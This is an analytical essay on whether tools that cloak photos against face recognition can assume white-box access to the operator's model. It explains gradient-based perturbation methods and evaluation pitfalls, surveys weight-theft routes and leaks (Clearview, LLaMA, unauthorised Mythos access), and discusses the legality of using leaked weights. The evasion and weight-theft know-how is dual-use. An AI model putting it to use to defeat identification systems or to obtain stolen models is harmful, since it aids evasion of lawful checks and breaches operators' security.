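# Whether white-box access to a face recognition model is a realistic assumption

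## How face recognition works and what it means to see inside the model

Face recognition is the automated comparison of faces in pictures, either to confirm that someone is who they claim to be or to identify a stranger. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) dates the first fully automated system to 1973. Phones now use it to unlock, airports use it to check travellers, and police forces use it to look for suspects. It has become very accurate under good conditions. In US government tests that match border photographs against visa photographs, the best systems miss only 0.13% of the people they should find among 12.4 million.

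Researchers have built dozens of tools to help people avoid face recognition. Many alter a photograph, or the face itself, so that the software finds no match. Their makers often design or test them as if they could read the numbers inside the recognition model, a condition security researchers call white-box access. Whether that is realistic depends partly on law and industry practice, but it helps to know first what the model does and what a tool maker gains by seeing inside it.

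### From photograph to match

A recognition system works in two phases. During enrolment, the operator (the company, agency or individual running the system) collects pictures of known people, converts each face into a list of numbers and stores the lists, with the people's names, in a gallery. During recognition, the software converts a new picture, the query, in the same way and looks for a stored list that resembles it. Verification compares the query with one enrolled person, as when someone unlocks a phone, while identification searches the whole gallery. Most protection tools target identification because it often runs without the person's consent, which verification requires (*SoK*, a review of such tools by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021).

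*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) follows a single frame from a street camera through a typical modern face recognition system and counts what remains at each stage. The frame holds about two million pixel values. A face detector, itself a neural network, finds the face and marks five points on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then turns and scales the face until those points are in standard positions, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. Alignment can affect accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a rise in one well-known model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% once its developers added this step.

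The cropped face then goes into the embedding model, the part of the system that matters most here. The model turns the crop into an embedding, typically a list of 512 numbers that defines a point in 512-dimensional space. Earlier networks learned to sort faces into a fixed list of identities, and engineers used the output of a middle layer as the embedding for people not on the list. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained the embedding directly. They showed the network three pictures at a time and adjusted it until one picture of a person was closer, by a fixed margin, to another picture of that person than to a picture of someone else. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) changed the training so that the angle between embeddings indicates whether two faces belong to the same person, and their design is still a standard one.

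In training, the network learns a large set of numbers called weights. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) together determine what the model computes. The larger network that Deng and colleagues describe takes up about 250 megabytes, and they released pretrained versions. It also works on people who were not in its training data, as their tests on such people showed. An operator can therefore enrol a new person by running the model once on a photograph, with no further training.

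To compare two embeddings a and b, most current systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The operator picks a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score exceeds it. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system assembled from public parts, uses a threshold of 0.35 and needs about two kilobytes of memory per enrolled face.

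Thresholds from different systems are not comparable. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64, while Essex Police has used 55 on a different supplier's scale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Thresholds also change. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that in 2024 officials raised the threshold on the UK's national police database after tests showed more false matches for some demographic groups. False matches fell, but so did successful ones, and police chiefs lowered the threshold again within the month. A tool that pushes a score just below the current threshold may therefore fail if the threshold is lowered. Some searches have no threshold. The software returns a ranked list of the nearest entries for an investigator to review, and a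 person escapes notice only if enough other people rank above them.

### Protection as an optimisation problem

The defender here is the person who wants to avoid recognition, or someone making a tool for that person. The defender could try to disrupt any stage of the pipeline, but many tools target the embedding because every later stage depends on those 512 numbers. *AuraMask* (2026), a set of protective image filters, is based on this reasoning.

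Write x for the aligned photograph, f for the embedding model and g for the person's stored embedding. The defender looks for a change d to the photograph that solves

minimise cos( f(x + d), g ), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i.

The change d is the protective perturbation, or cloak. The budget e limits d so that friends still see an ordinary photograph. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software collection for disguising faces, has a default budget of 8/255, so no colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8.

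The defender seldom has g, which is stored in the operator's database. The usual substitute is f(x), the embedding of the defender's own clean photograph, as in the formula of *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026). This is reasonable because a good face recognition model places two pictures of the same person close together, so moving away from f(x) usually means moving away from g as well.

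How does one find d? A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 values, and trying combinations at random is hopeless. The gradient solves the problem. It is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the similarity score s changes when that value rises slightly. For small changes,

change in s ≈ Σ dᵢ · (∂s/∂xᵢ).

The score then falls most if every value moves by the full allowed amount e in whichever direction lowers it, for a total drop of about e · Σ |∂s/∂xᵢ|. Each contribution is tiny, but all 37,632 lower the score, whereas in a random pattern of equal strength most of them cancel. If every pixel value mattered equally, the computed pattern would move the score about 194 times (the square root of 37,632) as far as a typical random one, which is why a change too faint to notice has to be calculated.

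The approximation holds only for small steps, so the software takes many of them and recomputes the gradient each time, a method called projected gradient descent. *FDeID-Toolbox* defaults to 20 steps of 2/255. Those steps could add up to 40 levels of brightness, so after each one the software trims the change back to the budget. *SRAP* (2026), a tool against face-swapping, works the same way and also keeps every pixel within the range an image file can hold. When f(x) stands in for g, the score begins at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the search needs a small random change to get started.

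Computing the gradient exactly requires the weights, because the calculation, called backpropagation, works back from the score through the network and uses each layer's weights. Someone who can only submit pictures and read the scores could instead estimate the gradient by changing pixel values slightly, one at a time, and recording how the score changes. This takes about 37,632 queries for one gradient and about 750,000 for twenty steps. More efficient methods need far fewer queries, but they still require a system that responds to them.

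The other route is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, one the defender has access to, and rely on it to work on the operator's model too. Researchers call this carry-over "transfer". It happens often enough that whole families of tools depend on it, but its frequency and strength vary a great deal.

### Degrees of access

White-box access means knowing the model's architecture and weights, so its gradients can be computed exactly. Some definitions are wider. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes the training data, so under its definition someone with the weights but not the data has only grey-box access. The narrower definition suits this question because the calculation above does not use training data.

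Grey-box access means knowing some parts of a system and not others. A defender might know the architecture but not the weights, or might know which public face detector the operator runs.

Someone with black-box access to a model can send it inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see inside it. Anyone with an account at an online face-comparison service has this kind of access.

With no-box access, the defender cannot even send queries to the model. If someone's holiday pictures end up in the database of a company that sells searches only to police, that person cannot test a cloak on the company's model before relying on it.

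Many papers do not separate black-box from no-box access. Kilany and Mahfouz, for example, describe a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing of the target's internals, works on other models and hopes the attack transfers to the target. By the definitions used here, that is a no-box attacker with a surrogate. A claim that a tool "works in the black-box setting" may therefore refer to a defender who could query the target thousands of times or to one who never queried it.

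### Attackers who are defenders

The names for the parties are even more confusing, because papers disagree about who the attacker is. In computer security, altering an input to make a neural network fail is called an attack, so a person who does this to protect their own face becomes the attacker. Wenger and colleagues write that this person "takes the role of an attacker". *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), which presents one of the best-known cloaking tools, calls users the attackers and the companies tracking them the targets. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the owner of the photograph the protector and the operator the adversary. Kilany and Mahfouz's survey uses "defense" for the methods an operator uses to detect or remove perturbations. In *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019), the attacker is someone else, who tries to reconstruct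 faces from the similarity scores that a system returns.

So "the attacker has white-box access" can be good or bad news for the person in the photograph, depending on whom the paper calls the attacker. Here, "defender" always means the person resisting recognition, and "operator" means whoever runs the system. Papers also use several names for the defender's aim, including evasion, dodging and obfuscation. Impersonation is a separate and harder aim, in which the altered face has to match one particular other person.

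### Which picture the defender alters

So far the altered picture has been the query. The gallery holds a clean photograph, and the defender changes the new one, or wears something that changes it, so that the two don't match. This requires the defender to have access to the picture before the operator does, which is easy with an upload and difficult with a street camera.

The defender can instead alter the pictures that the operator will use as references. If the gallery is filled with cloaked photographs from social media, the stored embedding is wrong, and the embedding of a clean picture from a street camera will not be close to it. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the mathematics hardly changes, but the practical demands are different. Since the system reports the closest entry, one clean photograph stored under the defender's name, perhaps posted by a relative, may be enough to restore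 the match. The defender also has to cloak each picture before the operator copies it, and cannot revise the cloak afterward.

Fawkes takes this approach. For each photograph, the software picks a picture of a very different person and searches for a faint change, called a cloak, that moves the photograph's embedding towards that person's. Shan and colleagues first assume that the user and the tracker have the same embedding model, reasoning that only a few large ones are in circulation, and relax the assumption later. They describe the tracker as training a model on the cloaked pictures, whereas Wenger and colleagues class the same tool as an attack on the gallery. The difference is small if the tracker only adds a few layers to an existing embedding model. But if the tracker uses the pictures to train the embedding model itself, the model that the user needs to mislead does not yet exist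 when the user computes the cloak.

### The case for assuming access

Wenger and colleagues found that seven of thirty tools assume white-box access, and called the assumption "often unrealistic in practice". Kilany and Mahfouz agree that model designers usually keep their parameters private. There are three arguments against this view. The first is that an operator's weights can leak through theft, carelessness or a disaffected employee. The second is that regulators or courts may force operators to hand over their models. *Invisible Mask* (2018), a paper on deceiving face recognition with infrared light, makes the third argument, that developers rarely train their own models and tend to use well-known pretrained ones or buy them from a specialist, so a defender can obtain the same weights or similar ones.

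## What white-box access has to include, and whom the assumption favours

All three arguments appear in a single paragraph by Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, a scheme to protect people whose photographs a face search company has already copied. Other users upload decoys, which are pictures altered so that their embeddings lie close to the protected person's and crowd that person out of the search results. Evtimov and colleagues assume that these helpers have the company's model and weights, which they call "not unreasonable" because of the three arguments. The scheme needs two to four decoys for every clean photograph in the company's database if the helpers have the model; otherwise, they have to alter their pictures more heavily and supply more of them.

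But the model and its weights are only part of what decides whether a search finds someone. Wenger and colleagues write the goal of a protective tool as

C(F(G(x))) ≠ P,

where G prepares the picture x, F computes the embedding, C compares it with the stored ones, and the answer has to be someone other than the person P. White-box access, as defined earlier, covers F. A defender can have all of F and still know little about G and C.

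### What each part is worth

*FaceSec*, a 2021 experiment by Tong, Chen and colleagues, gives rough values for the parts of F. The researchers trained five recognition systems to tell 100 people apart, then tried to make each system misidentify one photograph of each person. They digitally applied four kinds of alteration: faint noise over the whole picture, patterned glasses frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a coloured grid on a face mask. They also varied what the defender knew. A defender without the architecture computed the alteration on four other networks together, and one without the training pictures used different pictures of the same people. A defender with both could rebuild the system and compute exact gradients, which amounts to white-box access.

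The table shows the share of photographs that the systems misidentified. The averages, calculated here from the published results, cover all twenty pairings of system and alteration.

| What the defender knew | Average | Stickers, FaceNet | Stickers, ArcFace (101 layers) | Faint noise, ArcFace (50 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29% | 1% | 4% | 87% |
| Training pictures | 33% | 1% | 4% | 90% |
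| Architecture | 63% | 92% | 8% | 81% |
| Both | 99% | 100% | 95% | 99% |

Knowing the training pictures barely helped, but knowing the architecture more than doubled the average, and full access added about a further 35 points. The pattern did not hold everywhere. Stickers were nearly useless against the largest ArcFace network until the defender had full access, and faint noise worked well on the 50-layer network even when the defender knew nothing about the network.

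The high value of knowing the architecture may be partly an artefact of how the systems were trained. Tong and colleagues built each of the five systems by taking the public pretrained model with the same architecture and training it further on the 100 people. If they built the surrogates the same way, as their description suggests, then a defender who "knew the architecture" also had weights close to the target's. In that case the experiment measured the benefit of sharing a public starting point with the operator more than the benefit of knowing the architecture.

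The next part is the face detector, which belongs to G. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the defender the operator's exact recognition model and varied only how the picture was prepared. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three methods and tested them with seven public detectors, which each crop the face somewhat differently. When the defender had used the operator's detector, at least 99% of the altered pictures escaped a match. When the detectors differed, success for LowKey, a well-known cloaking tool, fell to 22% in the worst pairings but stayed at 99% or above between MTCNN and RetinaFace, which crop faces in much the same way.

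A defender who has the weights but not the detector can still lose most of the protection. Computing the perturbation over several likely detectors at once partly remedies this. It raised LowKey's success against one mismatched detector from 66% to 90%.

The perturbation lost some of its effect even with the right detector. It changes the detector's input as well as the recognition model's, so the detector draws its box in a slightly different place and the perturbation is no longer quite where its maker intended. In most of their tests, Croft and colleagues kept the box from the clean photograph. When they ran the detector again on the altered pictures, as a real system would, the average similarity for LowKey rose from −0.58 to −0.30. That is still low enough to prevent most matches, but the tool lost about a fifth of its effect.

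Croft and colleagues also compared four standard formulas for resizing the face and found that the operator's choice among them hardly mattered. It does matter which area of the photograph the software resizes, and by how much. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined the published evaluations of thirteen protective tools in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. Of the post-2021 evaluations they could read, none included the alignment step that deployed systems use. Those evaluations shrank the whole photograph, or a rough box around the face, to the model's input size.

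Parlayıcı and colleagues then put the same altered photographs through both kinds of preparation. For a standard gradient method, the share of protected photographs fell from 54.8% to 24.4% under the realistic one. For a method that concentrates its changes on the face, it fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. The standard method was extremely sensitive to position. On one model, moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken image cut its success from 66% to 10.5%. When the researchers computed its perturbation through the alignment step, success under realistic conditions rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, a gain of about 50 points from knowing the alignment. These tests all used a recognition model that was not used to compute the perturbation, so the gain applies to a defender without the weights. A defender with them might lose less by not knowing the alignment.

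The match threshold belongs to C and can't be worked out from the weights. Suppose two ordinary photographs of someone score 0.75 on the operator's model, and the defender uses the weights to compute a perturbation that lowers the score to 0.25. (A perturbation computed on a surrogate would usually lower it by less.) The system reports no match if the operator's threshold is 0.30, but another operator running the same model with a threshold of 0.20 would still find the person. A defender who doesn't know the threshold has to push the score as low as possible and accept a more visible change to the picture.

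Some tools take the threshold into account. *AuraMask* subtracts it from the size of the similarity score when training its filters. Subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged, so the filter gets no stronger, but the tool maker can tell from a negative result that the picture has passed below the threshold. This is useful only if the threshold is right. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of the thirteen tools they examined used the same four thresholds, one per recognition model, ranging from 0.167 to 0.409. None of the papers explained where these values came from. The thresholds are supposed to let through 1% of comparisons between different people, but on whole photographs they let through between 2.3% and 5.4%.

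An error of that size can considerably change a tool's reported performance. AMT-GAN applies digital make-up to try to make one person match another, so a low threshold inflates its success rate. In a reproduction by Parlayıcı and colleagues, that rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% when they corrected only the threshold.

The gallery is the part of C that defenders can least expect to know. Tool makers often test a cloak by comparing the altered photograph with the clean original, but an operator will normally compare two different photographs. Measurements by Croft and colleagues show how much easier the tool makers' test is. When a perturbation had almost no effect, a clean photograph scored 0.99 against the altered copy of itself and 0.47, on average, against altered copies of nine other photographs of the same person. With LowKey, these scores were −0.59 and −0.25, so the first fell by 1.58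 and the second by only 0.72. White-box access also doesn't remove old pictures from the gallery, which is why *FoggySight* needs decoys even when the helpers have the model.

### Four conditions

An argument that defenders have white-box access to an operator's model must therefore establish four things:

1. The weights are available outside the operator's organisation.
2. They are the weights that this operator uses.
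3. The defender can lawfully obtain and run them.
4. The operator is still using them when it searches for the photograph.

Even then the defender has only F, and needs to know or guess the detector, the alignment and the threshold.

Tools that their makers describe as white-box often meet only some of these conditions. In *Ulixes* (2020), a cloaking tool, the defender does not know which recognition software the operator uses but has full access to one or more candidates. The operator may be using a different model. In *StyleAdv*, a photo-editing tool, Le and Carlsson consider defenders who have full access to the operator's model, who can only query it, and who do not know which model it is. Le and Carlsson expect the best results with full access. A defender who does not know the model has to choose stand-ins based on earlier experiments.

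The lawfulness condition applies mainly to the tool maker. The filters in *AuraMask* are neural networks trained in advance against public recognition models, so someone who applies one to a photograph needs no access to those models. A single organisation with lawful access could therefore serve millions of people. But a known organisation that distributes a tool built from leaked weights is easier to sue than an individual who downloads the weights.

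*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on deceiving neural networks, notes that the white-box scenario implies that the owner commits to a model first and the person trying to fool it responds. That order fits someone who alters a picture just before uploading it to a running system, but not someone who posts a photograph today that is searched three years later, when the operator may have changed the model. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) deals with the extreme case, in which the operator has not yet trained its model.

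Each of the three arguments for access supports some of these conditions better than others. A leak makes weights available but may not make them lawful to use. A regulator that demands a model may keep it confidential, and then the defender gains nothing. A public model is available and usually easier to use lawfully, so the main doubt is whether the operator uses it. None of the three arguments establishes by itself that the operator will keep using the model.

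### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers have another reason to assume white-box access, which applies even if no attacker has the weights. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning and argue that anyone who claims a model resists manipulation should test it against an attacker who knows its inner workings completely.

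They allow a secret only if its owner can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's weights are part of the design, which Kerckhoffs would treat as known, or something closer to a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, build a secret key into their system and leave out the white-box case, because an attacker who knew the key would have more than the principle allows. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes an intermediate level, translucent-box access, in which the attacker knows how the owner trained the model but not the resulting weights. According to the paper, this level also satisfies the principle, and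 full white-box access is strictly more powerful. Kerckhoffs's principle alone therefore does not require the assumption that the attacker knows the weights.

Under the two conditions set by Carlini and colleagues, though, the weights of a face recognition model are a poor choice of secret. Replacing them means obtaining another model and recomputing every embedding in the gallery, since embeddings from different models are not comparable. If outsiders can query the system, they can also learn about the model from its outputs. A prudent operator should plan for the weights to become known.

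That advice is about how to design and test a system, not how often weights get out. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences for machine learning systems, argues that in security-sensitive settings an attacker would need a well-placed insider to have complete knowledge. Even an insider could not predict a defence that makes random choices each time it runs. These positions are compatible, since it may be sensible for an operator to prepare for an attacker with the weights even if a member of the public would be unwise to count on having them.

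### Caution for one side, optimism for the other

The assumption of white-box access came to protective tools from a field that mostly takes the operator's side. For *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues read the social impact statements from 88 papers about attacks on machine learning at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. They judged that 62 of the statements treated resistance to attack as good whatever the system was for. Of the 88, 38 portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and the rest gave no clear indication. These are judgements about short statements from one conference, but they fit the field's usual vocabulary, in which a person hiding from a camera is the attacker. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a recognition system cannot tell whether a person in a mask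 is a protester or a bank robber.

Assuming white-box access is cautious when the operator is the one at risk. If a company tests its border gates against an attacker who has the model's weights and the gates withstand the attack, they should also withstand an attacker who knows less. If nobody ever gets the weights, the company has spent more on security than it needed to.

The same assumption is optimistic when it supports a promise to the defender. The stickers that Tong and colleagues tested against the largest ArcFace network succeeded 95% of the time with full access to the system and 4% of the time with no knowledge of it. A tool maker who advertised the 95% figure to people with no knowledge of the system would badly mislead them, and they might post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

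A cautious promise would instead assume a capable operator. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites Kerckhoffs's principle to justify this assumption. Protective tools have to be public for people to use them, so an operator can run them too. Guo and colleagues passed 2,048 photographs of 1,024 people through each of four such tools and trained a recognition model on the results, which required no knowledge of how the tools worked inside. When they matched protected pictures against unprotected ones, the correct person came first in 48% to 90% of searches, depending on the tool.

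A third use of white-box access is to give the defender a best case. A researcher who wants to show that a kind of cloaking does not work can give the defender the weights and see whether it still fails. A defender can always ignore the weights, so the best result with them is at least as good as the best result without them. If even the best possible cloak made with the weights fails, then any cloak made without them will fail too. But if cloaking succeeds with the weights, it may still fail without them.

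This holds for the best possible cloak, but an experiment only tests the one that the researcher's software found. In the table above, faint noise succeeded against the 50-layer ArcFace network 87% of the time for a defender who knew nothing and 81% for one who knew the architecture. The extra knowledge can't itself have done any harm, but the researchers had also switched from computing the noise on four networks together to computing it on one, which may have been a worse method. In a more striking failure, one of Croft and colleagues' three methods left the average similarity at 0.87 when they computed its perturbations with the crudest resizing formula, even though the defender had the weights and the operator used the same formula. When both sides used any one of the other formulas, the same method brought the similarity below zero. Someone who had tried only the crudest formula might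 have concluded that the recognition model was almost immune.

Exact gradients can also be unhelpful. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks trained on voting data and found that some were so confident that numerical rounding turned their gradients into zeros. This left the attack with no direction to follow and made the models look robust. Using a different formula for the score solved the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image classifiers that compress their input to clean it up. At the largest perturbations, gradients from an approximate substitute sometimes worked better than the true ones.

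Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks for this kind of failure, including starting the search from a random point, confirming that doubling the number of steps doesn't improve the success rate, and raising the budget until the attack succeeds every time. They also suggest trying attacks that use no gradients and attacks computed on a surrogate. Both should do worse than an attack that uses the weights. If either does better, the white-box result is not a best case.

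## Leaks from the organisations that run face recognition

The argument from leaks is that even organisations that guard their secrets well sometimes lose them, and anyone who gains access to a model's weights file can copy it. A defender may therefore one day have the weights of the model used by the operator they want to avoid.

The first premise is well supported. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts on security and AI. Its examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. A company that sells face searches is unlikely to be better protected than all of these.

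Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the RAND study from weights to the know-how behind AI models. They consider weights easier to guard, since a company can keep them on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But a thief with the weight file can run the model at once, whereas one with only the know-how still needs data, computing power and skilled engineers.

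Both studies concern the largest AI models. RAND assumes that these take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. The ArcFace model described earlier takes up about 250 megabytes, so an employee could carry it out on a memory stick or send it over the company's network, where the transfer might not stand out from ordinary traffic. In this respect, face recognition weights are easier to steal than the ones RAND studied.

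### Routes out of a company

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or finding a badly configured server or a second copy of the file in a less secure place. Attackers can also go through suppliers with access to the company's information. Some methods involve bribery, extortion or getting an accomplice hired, and the most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

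The study found evidence that attackers have used the great majority of these methods, though against digital systems in general and not necessarily to steal weights. It also scored how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A high score therefore doesn't mean attackers often steal weights, and the study gives no yearly rate of theft.

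There have probably been more thefts than are publicly known. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of operations they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Such thefts should worry a company, but they help a defender only if someone puts the model file where members of the public, or at least tool makers, can get it. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to publish a stolen face recognition model, and a criminal may prefer to sell it.

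### Clearview AI, 2020

Clearview AI, an American company, lets police search for a face among photographs it copied from social media. In 2020 it said it had about three billion of them. The decoys in *FoggySight* are meant to defeat this kind of operator.

According to TechCrunch's *Security lapse exposed Clearview AI source code* (2020), Mossab Hussein, chief security officer at the Dubai firm SpiderSilk, found the online repository where Clearview kept its source code. The repository had a password, but a wrong setting let anyone register and log in. The code was enough to build and run Clearview's apps from scratch. The repository also contained secret keys to the company's cloud storage, which held finished apps for Windows, Mac, Android and iPhone, early test versions, and about 70,000 videos from a camera in the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building. Other credentials in the repository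 could have given access to the company's internal Slack messages without a password.

Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the flaw had exposed no personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the videos of residents entering and leaving their building. Ton-That also said that a full forensic audit had found no other unauthorised access, and that the company had changed the keys. Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* gives the same account. SC Media's *Clearview AI source code, facial recognition apps, data exposed* notes that this was Clearview's second lapse in two months, after a hacker stole its client list in February.

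None of these three reports mentions the recognition weights. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software* specifies that the source code for the apps was exposed, though its headline might suggest that the weights were too. The Mac app connected to Clearview's database over the internet, so it probably did not need to contain the recognition model. A copy of the weights may have been in the cloud storage, and Ton-That's denial did not cover the model. But there is no report that Hussein found a copy, and he told the company about the flaw instead of publishing its files.

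The exposure could still have been useful to a defender. Source code can reveal which face detector a company uses, how it aligns faces and where it sets its threshold, if the repository includes that code. Hussein said the iPhone app needed no login, and he took screenshots of it using a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg. A defender with a working copy could have tested cloaked pictures against the real system, which is black-box access. The case is good evidence that a face recognition company can lose closely held files, but it doesn't show that any company has lost its model weights.

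### LLaMA, 2023

For a clear case of leaked weights, one has to look outside face recognition, to language models. In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. The following month, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a system in which people who download a file also share it with others. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, confirmed that anyone could download and alter the model. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

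A developer who posts as shawwn described first-hand how quickly the file became impossible to take back. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but the pieces that had already arrived included the private download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and shawwn shared it publicly. Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later, shawwn had put a full copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Meta's link had delivered 220 megabytes per second. At that speed, a face recognition model of the size mentioned above would download in little more than a second.

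Meta had sent the weights to outsiders, and shawwn believed that one of these recipients, not an employee, had leaked them. Nobody seems to have broken into Meta. The risk of such a leak grows with the number of people who receive the file. An operator that runs its model only on its own servers avoids this risk, while a vendor that ships weights to users' devices takes on a different one.

### Mythos, 2026

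News reports also use "leak" for something much weaker, unauthorised access to a model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, and withheld it from everyone else for fear that hackers would misuse it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed where the model was located by using the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company.

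The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the unauthorized users guessed a web address. They could submit requests to a model that someone else was running and read its replies. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had detected no breach outside a supplier's systems. None of these accounts describes weights leaving the company, though none expressly rules it out.

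A defender who got into a face search service this way would have black-box access, which the operator can end by closing an account or changing an address. Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA once other people had the file.

### Some operator's leak or this operator's leak

Even if face recognition weights do leak from time to time, a defender needs the weights of a particular operator. Suppose there are ten operators, each with its own model, and each has a 10% chance of leaking it in any given year, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, as nobody has published a real rate. The chance that at least one of the ten leaks in a year is

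1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A face recognition model will probably leak from at least one operator this year, but the chance of a leak from any particular operator is 10%.

| What has to happen | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten operators leaks | 65% | 99% |
| One named operator leaks | 10% | 41% |
| Three named operators all leak | 0.1% | 7% |

The last row matters because a person's photographs may be in several operators' galleries, and evading one operator is little use if another can still identify the person. If the defender hears that at least one of the ten operators has leaked a model this year, but not which, the chance that it was the named operator rises only from 10% to about 15%. If thieves keep half of all leaked models and never publish them, the chance of a useful leak from the named operator is 5% a year.

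Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and making it can understate the risk to an operator. Suppose the ten operators all license the same model from one vendor, and each operator's copy has a 10% chance of leaking in a given year. One leak exposes all ten, so the chance that a particular operator's weights get out that year is 65%. The argument from leaks is therefore much stronger for a popular commercial model with many copies than for one that a single company trained and keeps on its own servers.

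### Whether the file is genuine

A defender who finds a file labelled as an operator's model can't trust the label just because the file recognises faces well, since anyone could rename a public pretrained model. An operator could even plant a false file so that people compute their cloaks on the wrong model.

A defender with query access to the operator's system can test whether the file is genuine. They submit a hundred pairs of photographs and compare the similarity scores with those the file produces for the same pairs. Two good models will mostly classify the same pairs as matches, but their exact scores will differ. Close agreement between the scores across all hundred pairs is therefore strong evidence that the file is genuine, provided the defender prepares the pictures as the operator does. A system that returns only a ranked list of names gives weaker evidence, and a defender with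 no-box access can't run the test.

The remaining evidence is about where the file came from, and it was unusually good for LLaMA. The torrent contained Meta's download link, Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked, and it then sent takedown requests that identified the model as its property. If an operator stayed silent, the defender would have to guess the file's origin.

A genuine leaked model can also perform badly if it is run with the wrong settings. Many early users of the leaked LLaMA weights thought the model was poor, but shawwn traced the problem to the settings in Meta's accompanying code and got impressive results after changing them. The same could happen with a face recognition model, because its embeddings are poor if the software crops or aligns faces differently from the training pictures. A defender who tried a real leaked model with the wrong alignment might discard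 it as a fake.

### The legality of using leaked weights

Meta's takedown notice described the posting of LLaMA as copyright infringement or unauthorised use, and the targeted repository went offline. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that US copyright covers weights at all. Copyright protects what a human author creates, and although people choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the weights. Copying a compiled program is infringement because a programmer wrote the original, but weights have no such original. Copyright also excludes purely functional things. Henderson and Lemley write about generative AI, but training sets the weights of a face recognition model in the same automated way. A court could reject their argument, and a host may remove a file without waiting for a court, as the LLaMA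 notice shows.

A licence gives the operator little protection against strangers because it binds only the customer or researcher who agreed to it. The operator could sue that person for passing the file on, but has no contract with a stranger who later downloads it.

Liability under hacking law depends on how a person gets the file. Henderson and Lemley read the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as punishing people who break into systems they have no right to enter, and not as controlling what people do with material they obtained lawfully. Someone who had used Clearview's exposed keys to search its storage for weights would have taken a much greater legal risk than someone who downloads a file from a public site.

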